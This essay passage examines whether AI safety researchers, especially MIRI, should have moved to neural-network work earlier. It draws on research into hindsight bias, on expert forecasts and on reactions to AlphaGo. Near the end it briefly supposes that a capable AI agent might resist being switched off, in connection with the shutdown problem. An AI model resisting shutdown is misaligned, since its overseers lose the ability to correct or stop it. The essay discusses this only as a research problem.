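Grace also found that the Asilomar scientists were concerned with experiments they could already do, while AI safety researchers were trying to prepare for systems that might not exist for decades. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, told her that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked briefly at 20 possible cases of early action against severe problems. None was a clear example of people preparing decades ahead without wide scientific concern, similar past problems or feedback on their efforts. AI safety may therefore have no close historical precedent.

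A field can also respond quickly to a danger that isn't there. Grace concluded that the accidental dangers that led to Asilomar had turned out to be almost non-existent, although scientists still disagreed about whether their predecessors should have known. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Laboratory safety still improved, which was useful regardless of the risk from recombinant DNA.

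## What could have been known at the time

AI safety researchers, like the scientists at Asilomar, are hard to judge fairly because we know how things turned out. Now that neural networks dominate AI, the signs of 2012 and 2013 look clearer than they did then. A fair judgement has to use what people wrote before they knew the result. In negligence cases, courts in many countries similarly judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

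### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments on it. In one, students read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible results. One group's passage left out the ending. Each of the other four groups read a different ending, and only one of these endings was true.

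Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Across several stories, the estimate for the reported outcome rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. If the odds doubled in the same way for someone who would have given neural networks a 20% chance in 2013, they would now think they would have said 33%.

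The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some bad defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. AlexNet's victory may be similar, since it seems much more important to people who know about GPT-3.

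Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know it, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Critics of MIRI's choices in 2013 face a similar task, because they have to work out how those choices looked to people who did not know the outcome.

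Some of this revision may be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is blue is 1/2 after two red and two blue draws, and properly rises to 4/7 after another blue. Similarly, the success of neural networks is good evidence that they were always more promising than most people believed, but not that people in 2013 had this evidence.

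Later research suggests that hindsight bias is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two reviews roughly agree.

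Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success (890 participants, with an effect size of 0.60) and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found an effect size of 0.12 among 431 Brazilians. The doubling of the odds is therefore probably towards the high end of what to expect.

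Outcome bias is the different mistake of judging a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a man with heart disease whose doctor chose an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the 8% figure both times, so the death told them nothing new about the risk. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a large effect. It appeared even among people who had said that outcomes should not count.

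Hindsight bias might lead a critic to insist that safety researchers in 2013 should have given neural networks a 60% chance of leading to advanced AI. A critic with outcome bias could accept that 15% was a reasonable estimate and still blame the researchers for working on something else.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

The best-known expert forecast from this period comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives the 170 respondents' median answers as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

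Only 29 of the respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the groups interested in general AI gave the earliest dates, so AI researchers as a whole would probably have given later ones.

Someone who took these numbers at face value in 2013 could have argued from them either for or against working on neural networks. A 10% chance by 2022 left only nine years to prepare, which was a good reason to start early on the leading techniques. But the 50% date was 2040, and a different technique might have been in the lead by then. Katja Grace and several colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and again in later years, too late to inform decisions made in 2013 or 2014.

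Predictions about Go are easier to check. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur grade a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Around the same time, a magazine profile of Rémi Coulom, a leading Go programmer, suggested that even ten years might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 20 months after Bostrom's book came out. It seems unfair to expect MIRI's logicians to have foreseen this if people who built Go programs for a living did not.

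Forecasters had mostly adjusted to AlphaGo's progress by the time it played Lee Sedol. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and users of Metaculus gave it 64%. Most of the surprise had come in January, with the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

Years later, Yudkowsky remembered these forecasts differently. He recalled that "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance and that he had bet on their side. Another forum member looked up the public figures and said this was false. Yudkowsky replied that both sites' figures also included ordinary users, and he linked to one superforecaster's comment as an example. He may well be right about the superforecasters, but others could question his memory only because the forecasts had been recorded.

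### Reactions to AlphaGo

The paper by Silver and colleagues astonished members of a mailing list for people who write Go-playing programs. One member wrote that the value network did what computer Go had failed to do for over 20 years. Simon Lucas struggled to think of another mature AI problem on which a new system had improved so much. A third pointed out that a member of the list had tried something similar the previous February, so the idea had not been completely out of reach.

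Yudkowsky reacted strongly too. According to a comment on *Google’s AlphaGo beats European Go champion Fan Hui five games to zero*, he wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that advanced AI might be near, though Deep Blue's chess victory and self-driving cars had not been. The method impressed him more than the result. AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best existing programs without looking ahead at all.

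People on LessWrong disagreed about this in *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), a discussion of the January announcement. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's argument proved too much, because people could have made the same argument when computers mastered checkers or chess. Those victories came in 1994 and 1997, as Silver and Hassabis noted in their announcement, and general AI had not followed. Another commenter answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for the rest of thought, so if neural networks could go from superhuman vision to superhuman Go, they might be getting close to superhuman ability at everything.

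Several commenters pointed out AlphaGo's limitations. It needed millions of positions to learn from, while people can learn some things from a single example. Go also has fixed rules and no hidden information, and every game ends with a clear winner. One commenter thought the result was no stronger a sign of advanced AI than the ImageNet result of 2012. If so, anyone persuaded by AlphaGo should have been persuaded by ImageNet more than three years earlier.

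In another thread, a commenter who worked in machine learning thought AlphaGo should bring people's forecasts forward "very little", since Go was a toy problem compared with anything in the physical world. Someone else objected that experts are often too close to technical difficulties to see the general trend, citing early transistor engineers. A third person answered that most trends people extrapolate do not continue, and that it is easy to pick out the ones that did afterwards.

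People even disagreed about what AlphaGo's lack of new ideas implied. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) said that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights". This made AlphaGo less important to anyone waiting for a breakthrough in the theory of intelligence, but MIRI's staff later took it as a sign that existing methods might go much further than they had thought.

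During the March match, a LessWrong member wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. One person replied that MIRI needed a design that people could predictably make safe, and that the only other fairly developed proposal they knew of was Paul Christiano's. Another compared MIRI to someone who studies nuclear safety but not nuclear physics, and so would not be the first to hear about surprises. A third said that doing AI research would have helped only if MIRI had been good at it.

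Two months later, MIRI announced that half its team would work on machine learning. The comment probably didn't influence this decision, but it shows that people outside MIRI had thought of the question before the announcement.

### Gwern and Krueger

Two people who followed the field give very different accounts of how much anyone could have foreseen. Gwern Branwen, a writer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, wrote in 2023 that everyone except Shane Legg of DeepMind had been wrong about deep learning's prospects and timing, including Branwen himself, who had been interested in neural networks in 2008. He thought even Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons. Legg had expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, based on growing computing power but also on discoveries in neuroscience that turned out to matter little.

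But David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in 2026 that the evidence about deep learning was already there at the time for people who could see it. In 2009 a professor had told him the conventional wisdom, that neural networks didn't work. In late 2012 he was thinking of giving up on a career in music, and happened to choose Geoffrey Hinton's online course. He learned about AlexNet and saw a network write text one character at a time. The text was mostly incoherent, but it included plausible new words. He had thought advanced AI was probably at least a century away, and now it seemed more like a couple of decades. In 2013 he started a master's degree in deep learning at Montreal, largely because he was worried about AI.

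The accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe different periods. Gwern was mainly describing 2008, when the best results he knew of were on handwritten digits. Krueger changed his mind after AlexNet came out in 2012.

Gwern's and Krueger's accounts also have opposite selection problems. Gwern could only judge people who had left some record of their views. Krueger was unknown in 2012, so he would not have been on anyone's list of forecasters, and there may have been others like him. Some students must have become equally excited about a technique that later failed, but they have little reason to write about it now, so we can't tell from Krueger's account how many were just as confident and wrong.

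Memory also affects both accounts. Fischhoff describes a study of people who predicted the results of Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Gwern was looking back about 15 years and Krueger about 13. Krueger might have been less certain in 2012 than he remembers, though his move to Montreal is good evidence that he took deep learning seriously.

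Hindsight bias could affect Gwern's account even though he says nobody saw it coming. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but still remembered their own expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. Gwern also has some reason to prefer his version, since a mistake is less embarrassing if everyone made it, while Krueger's version makes him look perceptive.

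Krueger quotes one record from the time, an email he sent to his laboratory during the debate that followed *Superintelligence*. In it, he said he agreed more with the "alarmists" and called for a radical refocusing of research. The email is strong evidence that someone in deep learning was worried by about 2015. It doesn't show when he expected advanced AI, so it can't confirm his memory of 2012.

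### When would moving half the field pay?

People who agreed about all the evidence could still reasonably have turned to neural networks years apart. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose the whole field works on theory that is useful whatever form advanced AI takes. Moving half of it to neural networks helps only if they lead to advanced AI, which has probability *p*. Suppose also that each extra person on a subject adds less than the one before:

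value of research on a subject = √(share of the field working on it)

Moving half the field reduces the value of the theory from 1 to √½, or about 0.71, a loss of 0.29. The new research on neural networks is worth 0.71 if they lead to advanced AI and nothing otherwise. The move therefore pays if:

0.71 × *p* > 0.29, or *p* > 0.41

The table shows estimates of *p* after each milestone, using four starting probabilities, or priors, for early 2012. Each milestone has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the milestone was if neural networks would lead to advanced AI than if they would not. Multiplying the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), by this ratio gives the new odds.

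| Milestone | Likelihood ratio | Prior 5% | Prior 15% | Prior 20% | Prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | 2 | 10% | 26% | 33% | **46%** |
| DQN, December 2013 | 1.5 | 14% | 35% | **43%** | 56% |
| AlphaGo, January 2016 | 2 | 24% | **51%** | 60% | 72% |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 1.2 | 27% | 56% | 64% | 76% |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 2 | **43%** | 72% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 | 69% | 88% | 92% | 95% |

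The bold figures are the first in each column above 41%. Someone with a prior of 30% should have moved half the field right after AlexNet, in time for 2013. Someone at 15% should have waited for AlphaGo in 2016, and someone at 5% for GPT-2. None of these priors was absurd in 2012. AI researchers disagreed about which approach to follow, and *An Anarchy of Methods* (2014) came out of a symposium where people from different subfields debated why they had committed their careers to different techniques.

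The ratios are as debatable as the priors. If AlphaGo's ratio were 1.2, as its doubters on LessWrong might have said, the person who started at 15% would have waited until the transformer. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each one already accounts for the earlier milestones. Another success for neural networks was less surprising after AlexNet and DQN, so its ratio might need to be smaller.

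Hindsight can easily make a timely move look late. Suppose a critic, like Fischhoff's students, doubles the odds in hindsight for the person who started at 15%. The starting probability becomes 26%, and it seems they should have moved in December 2013. If they moved in January 2016, when they should have, they would look two years late.

The usefulness of the work matters even more than the forecast. If early research on neural networks had been half as useful, because nobody knew what to do, the threshold would have been 83%, and even the person who started at 30% would have waited for GPT-2. If it had been twice as useful, because so few people were doing it, the threshold would have been 21%, and someone who started at 15% should have switched to it after AlexNet.

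Moving a single person is much easier to justify. In a field of 20 people, it takes only 0.025 from the theory and adds 0.22 × *p*, so it is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 11%. Everyone in the table was above that threshold before AlexNet except the person who started at 5%, who passed it with DQN. The threshold is close to the 10% that Christiano mentioned when he argued in 2016 for working on existing kinds of AI.

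### Was the field to blame?

The case for blaming MIRI's leaders is that they had reason at the time to work on neural networks. In October 2013 Muehlhauser already thought machine learning was probably the fastest route to human-level AI, yet the agenda MIRI published 14 months later had no topic devoted to neural networks. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a one in ten chance of human-level machines by 2022, so time might have been short. Krueger had no background in machine learning when he changed his plans after AlexNet, and MIRI could have asked one or two of its new recruits to do the same.

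The best answer is that people can expect a technology to succeed without knowing how to make it safe. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a system built mostly from machine learning safe, and in 2013 there were few examples of useful work to prove him wrong. This seems a good reason for half the field not to have moved in 2013, but a weak one for almost nobody moving, since one or two people could have found out whether useful work was possible.

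Others think the field moved at about the right time. AlphaGo came about a decade sooner than Go specialists had expected. Yudkowsky called it a sign within days, MIRI changed its plans within four months, and Amodei and colleagues published their agenda a month after that. One commenter believed that Yudkowsky had named Go as a warning sign beforehand. If so, he was applying a test he had set in advance, which is about the best protection against hindsight.

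But safety research takes years, so researchers who wait for convincing evidence may finish too late. Amodei and colleagues mostly came from machine learning already, and MIRI soon returned to other work, so it is also misleading to say that the field changed its mind in 2016. In the calculation above, someone who started at about 15% was right to move in 2016 but should still have assigned somebody to neural networks in 2012.

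A third view is that theoretical work was a sound choice whichever kind of AI succeeded. A capable agent might resist being switched off whether or not it is a neural network, and few people outside the AI risk community were studying this, while companies had commercial reasons to make neural networks reliable. Krueger himself writes that mainstream researchers took up alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) mostly because it made language models more useful. In his email from about 2015, he also pointed his deep learning colleagues to MIRI's work on the shutdown problem as an interesting open question.

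One objection to theoretical work is that it helps only if it describes the systems people end up building. A language model trained to predict text is not obviously an agent with a utility function, and MIRI's results did not come with a way to apply them to language models. Researchers who never test their ideas on real systems may also take a long time to notice that the ideas don't fit. Commercial interest also left some safety problems unaddressed. Krueger thinks the methods that companies adopted did little to make AI trustworthy.

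This argument justifies having some safety researchers work on theory, and perhaps most of them while neural networks seemed unlikely to lead to advanced AI, but not nearly all of them. The most reasonable criticism is that by the end of 2013 safety researchers had enough evidence to put a few people on neural networks full time, although they could defend keeping most of their effort on theory until 2016.

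Fischhoff argues that it is unfair and self-defeating to blame people for surprises without improving the system in which they made their decisions. MIRI's 2014 agenda could have stated which results would lead MIRI to move people to work on neural networks, and how many people it would move. Critics could then have compared what MIRI did with what it had planned, instead of guessing what its researchers should have believed.
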